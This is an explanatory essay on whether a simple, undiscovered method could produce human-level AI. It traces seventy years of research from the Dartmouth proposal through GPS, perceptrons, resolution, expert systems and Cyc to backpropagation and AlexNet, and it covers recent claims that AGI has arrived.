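# Is there a shortcut to human-level AI? What seventy years of research say about an undiscovered simple method

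## What a shortcut to human-level AI would be

Human-level AI is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Researchers have tried to build it since the 1950s, and some of them have always hoped for a shortcut: a compact idea about learning or reasoning that, once programmed and run, would make most of the piecemeal engineering unnecessary. The history of science gives that hope some support. In LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen writes that in the sixteenth century only a foolish optimist would have expected one small set of principles to account for the stars, the planets and the comets. Newton's theory of gravitation later accounted for all of them, and for the tides too. Nobody knows whether a small set of principles could also account for intelligence.

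The definition of human-level AI follows Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecasting study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson uses the more common name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The software has to do nearly all kinds of mental work as well as people do, and cost no more than a person would. A collection of narrower systems working together also counts.

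### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues in August 1955, is the founding document of this hope. It asked for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, the following summer. The study would start from the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers were optimistic in thinking that a well-chosen team could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer, but they did not promise a thinking machine in that time.

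The conjecture could be true even if an exact description of every feature of intelligence ran to a million pages. McCarthy and colleagues' hope for something compact shows in their timetable and in a remark about hardware. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Much of the later argument is about whether the main obstacle was a lack of ideas, as they believed, or a lack of computing power.

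The Dartmouth summer meeting was disorganized. John McCarthy, who had the idea for it, recalled it in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), warning that he had not checked his memories against documents. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he and his colleagues had requested, but not until December, when most people already had plans. Some invitees never came, and nearly all the others came for short stays that did not all overlap. McCarthy remembered "no real joint work". Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned checkers. By McCarthy's account, he and Minsky had theories. He judged the direct scientific result meagre and thought the meeting mattered mainly because it gave the field its name.

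The concentrated group effort that the four expected to produce an advance never took place, so the summer is a poor first example of a failed attempt. The decades that followed were a much fairer test.

### What researchers built instead

An algorithm is a finite list of steps exact enough for a machine to follow without judgement, like the method for long division taught in school. A natural way to act on the Dartmouth conjecture is to write algorithms for thinking itself. For the AI systems that dominate in 2026, developers instead wrote an algorithm for learning and applied it to enormous amounts of data.

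The system that learns is a neural network, a very large formula arranged in layers of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes on a result. These connection strengths are called parameters, or weights. A large network has billions of them, and training sets their values. Training a large language model, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with text. The computer feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. A technique called backpropagation calculates which way to shift each one. The computer repeats this process an immense number of times, one passage after another. Developers usually then add more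 rounds of training on other material and with other goals.

Nobody in this process has to describe how thinking works. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Mounk, the writer Robert Wright emphasizes that the Dartmouth group expected to understand the structure of thought well enough to copy it into a machine, while the builders of language models got their results without doing so. He is right about how the models were built, but this does not refute the group's conjecture, which concerned only what is possible in principle. A description of thought may still exist even though a machine learned without one.

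An engineer can state the core of the training procedure in a few pages, but the trained network is billions of numbers that no one can read through and understand. A "simple method" here means a procedure that can be stated in a few pages and yields human-level AI given enough data and computing power, however long the result is. Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means improving a system by adding compute, data and parameters while leaving the method nearly unchanged.

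### Whether human-level AI is already here

Some prominent people think human-level AI already exists. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked at a briefing whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes the briefing as proof that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, said flatly that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

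Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about generality, so he dates AGI to when machines acquired language. By Davidson's definition that is far too early, because the early models did most things much worse than people. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI decades ago, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. This is an odd objection, since Davidson's definition requires only parity with people. His other objection, that the system lacks a creative spark, would matter more if someone could measure creativity.

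Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more concrete objection, which is that machines still cannot drive a car under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. He was replying to Elon Musk, in an exchange covered by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Musk had declared that superintelligence had arrived after a mathematician at Anthropic announced, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has passed outside technical checks, though the institute that offers a prize for it has not yet recognised it. Other users answered LeCun that the teenager brings 17 years of earlier training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Driving is also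 partly a physical skill, so it is a slightly awkward test of a definition about cognitive tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a list in April that fits the definition better: current systems do not keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they make basic reasoning mistakes. A new employee with those faults would struggle in most office jobs. By October he still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia also reports that his colleague Shane Legg has raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

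Independent forecasters have moved the same way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, an AI company in 2027 would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. That milestone is narrower than human-level AI. The same group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to Davidson's definition, will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that range in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and thinks some people are overreacting. He also warns that forecasters are often predicting dates for different events.

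Human-level AI does not seem to have arrived as of late 2026, though it may soon. Even these forecasters, who are far from sceptical, expect it in the future.

### Short, cheap, or all at once

Joscha Bach, another of Musser's interviewees, says a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. Bach wants a better route to intelligence, whereas Davidson's definition sets no limit on how much a system reads. A system could be trained on every book ever printed and still qualify, provided it was cheap enough to use.

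People use the word "shortcut" for at least three things: a method that is short to write down, a method that takes little computing power to train and run, or a single discovery that replaces decades of accumulated work. These need not come together, although they more or less did with Newton.

Suppose someone has a mechanical test for human-level ability and writes a program that generates every possible program, shortest first, and applies the test to each. If any program can pass, this search will eventually find it, provided it doesn't get stuck on candidates that never stop running. The search program would be short, but its running time would grow exponentially. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that had tested a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would by now have finished those of about 117 bits, which is less than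 fifteen characters of ordinary text. The Dartmouth proposal described the general method of trying all possible answers in order, for any problem with checkable answers, and set it aside as inefficient.

It is easy to imagine the reverse, a mind that needs little computation but a very long description because it consists of thousands of fast, special-purpose mechanisms. Even if AI relies on simple ideas, one discovery may not be enough. Nielsen recounts a debate on AI in the 1980s at which the mathematician Jack Schwartz, asked for his opinion, said that some of the developments under discussion may lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen, who liked the answer, thinks the key to AI is simple, powerful ideas and that the field will need many of them.

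The term "shortcut" is most useful when defined strictly as a simple method that would reach human-level AI with far less effort, computing power or time than the route researchers are now following. Searching through all programs is a simple method that would work with unlimited computing power, but it isn't a shortcut because it needs too much of it.

### Existing and being found

Nielsen's own position looks inconsistent at first. He admits to a prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm for intelligence. He also doubts that anyone will ever find a really short one, by which he means a program of up to a thousand lines. But whether a simple method exists and whether researchers would find it are separate questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the other. The combination of a safe shows why. Ten digits are short to write and take seconds to use, yet a burglar without a clue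 may need ten billion attempts to hit on them. (Nielsen recommends searching as though the short program existed, because optimists discover more along the way. That is advice about how to do research, and it adds nothing to the odds.)

How much seventy years of failure should count depends on this distinction. Updating a probability on evidence means revising it according to how likely that evidence was under each hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that an undiscovered simple method existed in 1956, and believes that researchers would have had an 80% chance of finding it by now if it did. Since they have not found it, her probability should fall from 50% to about 17%. If she had given them only a 10% chance of finding it, her probability would fall only to about 47%. These figures are invented, but in general, the more likely a search was to succeed, the more its failure counts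 against the method's existence.

The example also assumes that nobody has found the method, which some researchers would dispute. There are three positions. The first is that no simple method exists, because intelligence is a large assembly of different mechanisms. Nielsen quotes Minsky as saying, "The trick is that there is no trick." The second is that researchers already have the simple method, training large neural networks, and that for most of those seventy years it lacked only the computing power. The third is that a simple method exists but nobody has discovered it yet.

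## The case that no simple method exists: the general methods that failed

Soon after the Dartmouth workshop, researchers invented several methods that could be described in a few pages and, in principle, applied to almost any problem. They all worked on small problems and then stalled. People who believe that no simple method exists see a pattern in these failures. They add that the AI programs that proved useful in practice in the 1970s and 1980s contained detailed knowledge about one subject and used only very simple reasoning.

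### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) at the RAND Corporation. Their earlier theorem-prover had found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but it could only do logic. In GPS they separated the strategy for solving problems from the knowledge of any particular problem, so a user could describe a new kind of problem without changing the strategy.

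Newell and Simon called the strategy means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the target, picks a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation doesn't apply yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it apply and works on that subgoal in the same way.

One of their examples is a small logic puzzle. The program must turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using only a fixed set of rules for rewriting expressions.

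1. At the start R stands on the left, and in the target it stands on the right. GPS looks up differences of position and finds a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and". The result is "(if not-P then Q) and R".
2. R now matches. The other part has an "if-then" where the target has an "or", and GPS finds two candidate rules for that difference. One applies only to expressions that already contain an "and" or an "or", so GPS would have to remove the "if-then" before it could use the rule for removing the "if-then". The new subgoal is no easier than the old one, and the program drops it.
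3. The other rule turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B". Here A is not-P, and the two negations cancel, which gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule also works on an "or", and it produces "(Q or P) and R", which is the target.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints the program's own record of this puzzle, which runs to sixteen numbered goals. The strategy carried over to other subjects, and George Ernst and Newell eventually got GPS to solve eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, simple integrals, and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river.

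For every new kind of problem, a person had to write down the objects, the operations, and the table that links differences to operations. In the logic puzzle, that table already contains much of the reasoning needed for the solution. Such a table is easy to write for the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody knows how to write one for finding out why a shop is losing customers.

The other obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If a problem offers 10 choices at each step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, and no machine of the 1950s came near that speed. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time. A rule of thumb that narrowed the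 ten choices to two would help far more. It would leave 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which the first computer could check in a thousandth of a second. Means-ends analysis provides some guidance of this kind, but only as much as the person who wrote the table knew about the problem.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, tried to avoid programming in any knowledge. His perceptron, which he introduced in 1957 and 1958, learned from examples. This ancestor of today's neural networks has a single layer of adjustable weights. It adds a constant b to the sum of its weighted inputs, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise.

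The learning rule has only three cases. If the output is right, the rule changes nothing. If the output is 0 and should be 1, it adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts each input from its weight and subtracts 1 from b.

Suppose the machine should learn "or", which means it should output 1 when at least one of two inputs is on. Both weights and b start at 0. For the input (1, 0) the total is 0, so the output is wrongly 0, and the rule raises the first weight and b to 1. For (0, 0) the total is now 1, so the output is wrongly 1, and the rule lowers b to 0. For (0, 1) the output is wrongly 0, so the rule raises the second weight and b to 1. Repeating (0, 0) then lowers b to 0 again. With both weights at 1 and b at 0, the machine gives the right answer for all four inputs.

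Rosenblatt and others proved that if any setting of the weights gets every example right, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to one day walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious.

The trouble is the condition in the guarantee. "Exclusive or", or XOR, is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ the machine would have to satisfy four conditions:

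- both inputs off: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so the learning rule will keep adjusting w₁, w₂ and b forever.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied such limits more generally in *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, for example, that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch of a picture cannot determine whether a drawn figure is in one piece. Adding a second layer solves XOR. One unit detects "at least one input is on", another detects "both are on", and a final unit outputs 1 when only the first is active. But Rosenblatt's rule requires the right output for every unit it trains, and nobody supplies these for the middle units. Minsky and Papert guessed that research on more layers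 would be sterile.

This guess turned out badly, since neural networks came back in the 1980s with a way to train the middle layers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, Papert retold the story as network researchers had come to tell it, as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White and brought back a pig's heart instead. In other words, readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had dealt with networks of one layer. Papert admitted that there was some hostility behind the research and said he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on the networks. He also thought his rivals were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks.

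The perceptron is therefore weak evidence that no simple method exists. The theorems about its limits are correct, but they apply to one short procedure, and another short procedure overcame those limits.

### Resolution

The third general method came from logic. In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that could replace the many rules in a logic textbook. It applies to two statements, one containing a claim and the other its denial. It removes the claim and the denial and joins what is left. From "it is raining or it is snowing" and "it is not raining or the street is wet", resolution gives "it is snowing or the street is wet".

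To prove a statement, the program adds its negation to the statements it already has and searches for a contradiction. Suppose it has "x is not human or x is mortal", for any x, and "Socrates is human". To prove that Socrates is mortal, it adds "Socrates is not mortal". Replacing x with Socrates in the first statement and resolving it with the added one gives "Socrates is not human". This contradicts "Socrates is human", so the proof is complete.

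Robinson proved that if a conclusion follows from the premises, resolution will eventually find a proof. This made it look feasible to write down what people know as statements in logic and use that one rule to draw the consequences. By 1969 Cordell Green had a program that answered questions and made simple plans for a robot this way.

"Eventually" could mean too long to be practical, because the number of pairs to try grows so quickly. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields something new, the program then has about 600 statements and some 177,000 pairs, and after one more round it has about 170 million pairs. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but the growth is typical. Most of the new statements are true but useless, and the rule provides no way to tell which ones matter.

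In 1985 Armin Haken showed that for some problems no clever ordering of the steps could help. Everyone can see that eleven pigeons don't fit into ten holes with one pigeon per hole. Written out in elementary logic, the shortest resolution proof of facts like this grows exponentially with the number of holes. People evidently have something that resolution lacks. It may be something small, though. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that short proofs exist if the program may also introduce new definitions as it goes along, and that addition takes a line to state. (Finding the useful definitions is another matter.)

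Resolution still has descendants in theorem-proving software and in the programming language Prolog. It failed only as a general recipe for thinking.

### The forecasts and the Lighthill report

The inventors of these methods expected much more from them. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

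In 1996, a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra from the 1930s. The next year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both came nearly thirty years later than predicted. The larger predictions failed on any reasonable reading of "twenty years" or "a generation". Stephen Graubard, the editor of Daedalus, partly blamed the name "artificial intelligence", which he thought encouraged the field's early enthusiasts to exaggerate.

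James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed the field for the Science Research Council in a 1973 report. He thought fairly well of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the work meant to connect them, mostly on robots and general-purpose problem-solving, and wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its members had promised. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded on toy problems, and those that did better relied on a lot of knowledge that people had supplied about the particular task. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

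The failed forecasts are good evidence that some of the best people in the field badly misjudged how hard the problem was, but they don't help much to explain why it was hard. We would expect them to fail if minds need a vast amount of detail, but also if the methods were nearly right and the computers were a million times too slow.

### Knowledge in place of method

A group at Stanford had meanwhile gone the other way. From 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues built Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory measurements. In Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, the program's record on one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, serves as the main exhibit for a general thesis. Each added source of knowledge left fewer structures to consider:

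| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the structures that remained. Rules for reading one kind of instrument removed a million. (That last step brought in a new measurement as well as new rules, so the rules don't deserve all the credit.)

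Such programs became known as expert systems. Mycin, which advised on infections, worked backwards from each possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. R1, which the computer company DEC used to configure its orders, worked forwards from the facts. Both are about the simplest ways to reason that a programmer could choose. The programs' skill came from the if-then rules that their builders had extracted from human experts, and 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many narrow jobs.

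Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about that task. They call this the Knowledge Principle and stress the word "specific". Finding an answer by search takes much more work than remembering it, they explain, so a competent system, like a competent person, mostly remembers. They compare two ways an engineer could speed up Dendral by a factor of 43 million, which are talking to chemists in 1965 or waiting until the 1990s and buying 43 million processors.

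They mocked their colleagues' wish for something more elegant, a secret ingredient like "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought", named after the few equations that govern electricity and magnetism. Douglas Lenat developed the point in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*. Physicists, he said, separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions and get their power from the laws. AI researchers had copied them and looked for laws of reasoning, when they should have worked on the initial conditions, meaning the knowledge a program starts with. He judged that thirty years of work on mathematical theories of thinking had not succeeded.

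One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's arguments supports their case less than they thought. They point out that a biochemist designing a drug could in principle calculate everything from Schrödinger's equation, but uses rules of thumb because the calculation takes far too long. But the equation is short, and she can't use it because she lacks the computing power. If intelligence were like chemistry in this respect, a simple method would exist, but it would need better computers to be practical.

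Lenat and Feigenbaum also allow an exception for tasks where the required level of performance is fixed. For example, they say a large enough speed-up might be enough to beat every human at chess without much knowledge. Deep Blue, which searched some 200 million positions a second, supported this ten years later, although its builders had also put in plenty of chess knowledge. Human-level AI is also a fixed level of performance, but Lenat and Feigenbaum do not discuss whether their exception might cover it.

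### Many mechanisms or one

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought most of a mind's complexity was in the facts it knows, while Minsky thought it was in the mind's machinery. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed researchers already understood deduction, analogy and other reasoning methods well enough, and said that intelligence doesn't require a sophisticated method that is still unknown.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a crowd of small processes called agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. In his example, a child building a tower of blocks has an agent for building, which calls on agents for starting the tower, adding a block and stopping. The agent for adding a block calls on others for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place, and these depend on agents for seeing and grasping. When Minsky said that the trick is that there is no trick, he meant that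 the mind's power comes from the great variety among its agents.

His evidence came largely from the brain, which has hundreds of regions with different architectures, many of them tied to particular mental abilities. Nielsen's LibreTexts chapter adds some support from evolutionary psychology. People in all cultures have music and dance, pronouns, verbs and swear words, which suggests that some specialized behaviour is innate.

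But Nielsen does not think the conclusion follows, because different regions may still have grown from common principles. He cites an experiment, reported in 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's group rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region then developed a map of cells responding to different visual orientations, like the one in the normal visual region but messier. In simple tests, the ferrets could learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. Nielsen warns that the tests measured only very rough vision, and the experiment did not test language or planning. Still, it weakens the inference from many regions to many principles, which Minsky's argument depends on.

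Papert had a subtler objection to universal mechanisms, aimed at both Newell's camp and the neural-network camp. He wrote in Daedalus that a biologist learns nothing about how a tiger looks from how life began. Similarly, a mechanism common to all thinking would not explain the difference between playing chess and falling in love. This seems right about psychology, but it does little to weaken the hope for a simple method, because an engineer could produce a mind with a simple procedure without being able to explain that mind.

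Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, gives the most sweeping statement of this view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He calls intelligence the complex expression of a complex set of principles. He describes it as a system of interdependent parts, like the organs of a body, in which every part is necessary but none is intelligent alone. It evolved, and evolution does not favour tidy designs. He attributes AI's failures to "physics envy", the search for one underlying process that would explain everything. In his account, each project treated one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, as the key and left out the rest.

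Yudkowsky acknowledges a weakness in arguing from failure. A failure shows that something was missing, but not what it was. Early AI programs had no senses, so one might say that researchers tried intelligence without senses and it didn't work. He notes that, by the same reasoning, they also tried intelligence without two legs and it didn't work.

He also observes that the field's most reused tools, such as search trees and neural networks, are ones a programmer can build from scratch, while more intricate programs were too much trouble to copy. This suggests that researchers mostly tried simple methods because those were the ones they could try. If so, a list of failed attempts would consist mostly of simple methods, regardless of which kind was more likely to succeed.

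Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, reaches a similar view from how technology usually improves. Most economic progress comes from a very large number of small innovations, and he sees little reason to expect minds to be different. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argued that a capable mind depends mainly on having a great deal of good content and less on its architecture, and that nobody should wait for a grand theory of intelligence. This is a sensible default for almost any technology, but people who believe in a simple method think intelligence may be an exception.

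### Cyc

Hanson particularly admired the Cyc project for taking content seriously. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and it followed the lesson of the failed general methods more faithfully than any other project in AI.

For his 1976 doctoral thesis, Lenat wrote a program called AM and gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb for spotting interesting ideas. AM rediscovered the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, that could also invent new rules of thumb, but it eventually stalled too. Lenat and Feigenbaum say they had expected processing time to be the limit. They concluded instead that a program can learn little if it starts with little knowledge, and that a machine would need a large part of everyday common sense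 before its learning could accelerate.

Expert systems also lacked the general knowledge that people fall back on when their expertise runs out. Lenat called this problem brittleness. He said in his talk that Mycin was better than most specialists at telling which of five kinds of meningitis a patient had, but that if someone asked it about a broken bicycle, it would diagnose the bicycle with meningitis.

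Lenat's team planned to write the general knowledge in by hand. They went through a desk encyclopedia and recorded what its writers assumed readers already knew. In one passage, they read that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened by the news. Readers can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon because they know that people live for one continuous stretch of time and have to be alive to be sad. No encyclopedia would print those facts, so the team had to type them in.

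Lenat described how such facts might help a program. A medical program might have a rule that a patient who answers yes to "Do you have headaches?" has headaches. If the program also contains facts about what it takes for one person to tell another something, it can infer how the rule might fail, for instance because the patient is lying or the doctor misheard.

In Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan, people would first enter knowledge by hand, the program would then learn faster by reading, and finally it would do its own research. They expected the hand-entry stage to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The reading stage might take another decade and end in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They said their evidence for this timetable was only suggestive. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat put his chance of dramatically changing the world at 2–10%. The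 profile also mentions critics who thought he was heading into a dead end.

The critics were right about Cyc. Over four decades it took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, ten times the labour and four times the money planned, and grew to some 30 million assertions. Lenat repeatedly announced that a breakthrough was close, but it never came. His company, Cycorp, was funded by military, intelligence and later commercial contracts. As far as anyone outside can tell, its commercial work was ordinary expert-system and database work of the kind IBM and Oracle also sell. The team never entered Cyc in the public tests other researchers use to compare systems, and few people outside the company used it. Lenat died in 2023, and by 2025 Cyc still showed no sign of general intelligence.

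People who think the failures of GPS and resolution count against simple methods should, by the same standard, count Cyc against their own view, since it was far larger and ran far longer than either. They can reply that the early general methods got only a few years on tiny computers, or that Cyc needed still more knowledge. The first reply is true, but it weakens their evidence against simple methods. Cyc's team could have given the second no matter how much knowledge the system had.

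The Knowledge Principle has held up fairly well. Large language models also have an enormous amount of specific knowledge and would be useless without it. But Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong to add that learning would not be an effective way to build up the first large stock of knowledge, so people had to craft it piece by piece. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes. Language models start with random weights and acquire their knowledge from text, with no hand-written stock to build on.

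Cyc's failure is therefore mostly evidence against hand-coding. It is little evidence against Minsky's version of the view, because Lenat's team was accumulating facts, while Minsky claimed that a mind needs many different kinds of machinery. But it does matter for the argument from knowledge, which was the best-documented part of the case. Someone can accept everything Lenat and Feigenbaum said about how much a mind has to know and still believe in a simple method, if the method can collect that knowledge itself.

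## The case that the simple method is already known and needed computing power

Many AI researchers think the field has had such a method since the 1980s. A neural network learns from examples by correcting its errors a little at a time, and the instructions for doing this fit on a few pages. On this view, the networks of the 1980s and 1990s disappointed because no computer was nearly powerful enough to train large ones, and neural networks started to work once computers were.

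The argument depends on two claims. The first is that the method is short, which is easy to check. The second is that most of the progress since then came from computing power rather than a long series of further ideas. Several groups have tried to measure this, and their estimates of how fast the methods improved range from about 2× to about 60× a year.

### How a network learns

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's output is. The slope of the loss for each weight is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. If the slope is positive, lowering the weight reduces the loss, and if it is negative, raising the weight does. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847.

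The hard part is getting the slopes. Backpropagation gets all of them from one run forwards through the network and one run backwards, which together take about as much computation as three ordinary runs. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and run the whole network again to see how the loss changes, but with a billion weights, that takes a billion runs for a single step. Backpropagation also solves the problem that held up the successors of the perceptron, because nobody could say what the units in the middle of a network should output.

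Suppose a network has one input, one middle unit and one output unit. The middle unit multiplies the input by w₁, and the output unit multiplies the result by w₂. Real units also do something like replacing negative totals with zero, but that makes no difference here because all the totals are positive. The input is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 3, and the correct output is 2.

1. Running forwards, the middle unit gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the output unit gives 1 × 3 = 3. The output is too high by 1. If the loss is the square of the error, it is also 1.
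2. The slope of a square is twice the thing squared, so the slope of the loss for the output is 2.
3. The output unit multiplies w₂ by 1, the middle unit's value. The slope for w₂ is therefore 2 × 1 = 2.
4. The output unit multiplies the middle unit's value by 3, so the slope for that value is 2 × 3 = 6. This replaces the missing "right answer" for the middle unit, because it shows which way the unit's value should move and how much that matters.
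5. The middle unit multiplies w₁ by the input, 2. The slope for w₁ is 6 × 2 = 12.
6. The program subtracts a hundredth of each slope from its weight, which gives w₂ = 2.98 and w₁ = 0.38. The output is now about 2.26, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.07.

In a deeper network the program repeats steps 4 and 5 for each layer, working back towards the input. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general technique in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that middle layers trained this way learn useful features by themselves.

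To train a language model, a program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a passage, the network uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is 1.61; with a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To write text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

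Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains what the network is trained to predict. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal about the world. Predicting chemistry textbooks accurately requires knowing some chemistry, and the surest way to predict the last line of a worked calculation is to do the calculation.

### The long wait for hardware

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits. Training took about three days on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy, a former research scientist at OpenAI, rebuilt this network in 2022 and modernized its training without making it bigger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this cut the error rate by 60%. So three decades of better technique improved the network even at its original size, but it could still only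 read digits.

Hinton has given four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people in the 1980s: the datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers started the weights at bad values, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The units of the time squashed the sum of their inputs into a range from 0 to 1, and the slope of that squashing function is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at each layer, so going back through ten layers can shrink the learning signal by a factor of a million and leave the early layers with almost nothing to learn from. The usual fix, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, takes one line of code. Researchers therefore needed new ideas as well as more computing power, although the ideas were small.

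The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built to recognize objects in photographs. It trained for about six days on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry in that year's ImageNet competition. A neural network researcher from 1989 would have found AlexNet's method familiar, but would not have had the computing power to train it. Training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, which would have taken about 15,000 years at a million operations a second, a fair speed for a late-1980s workstation.

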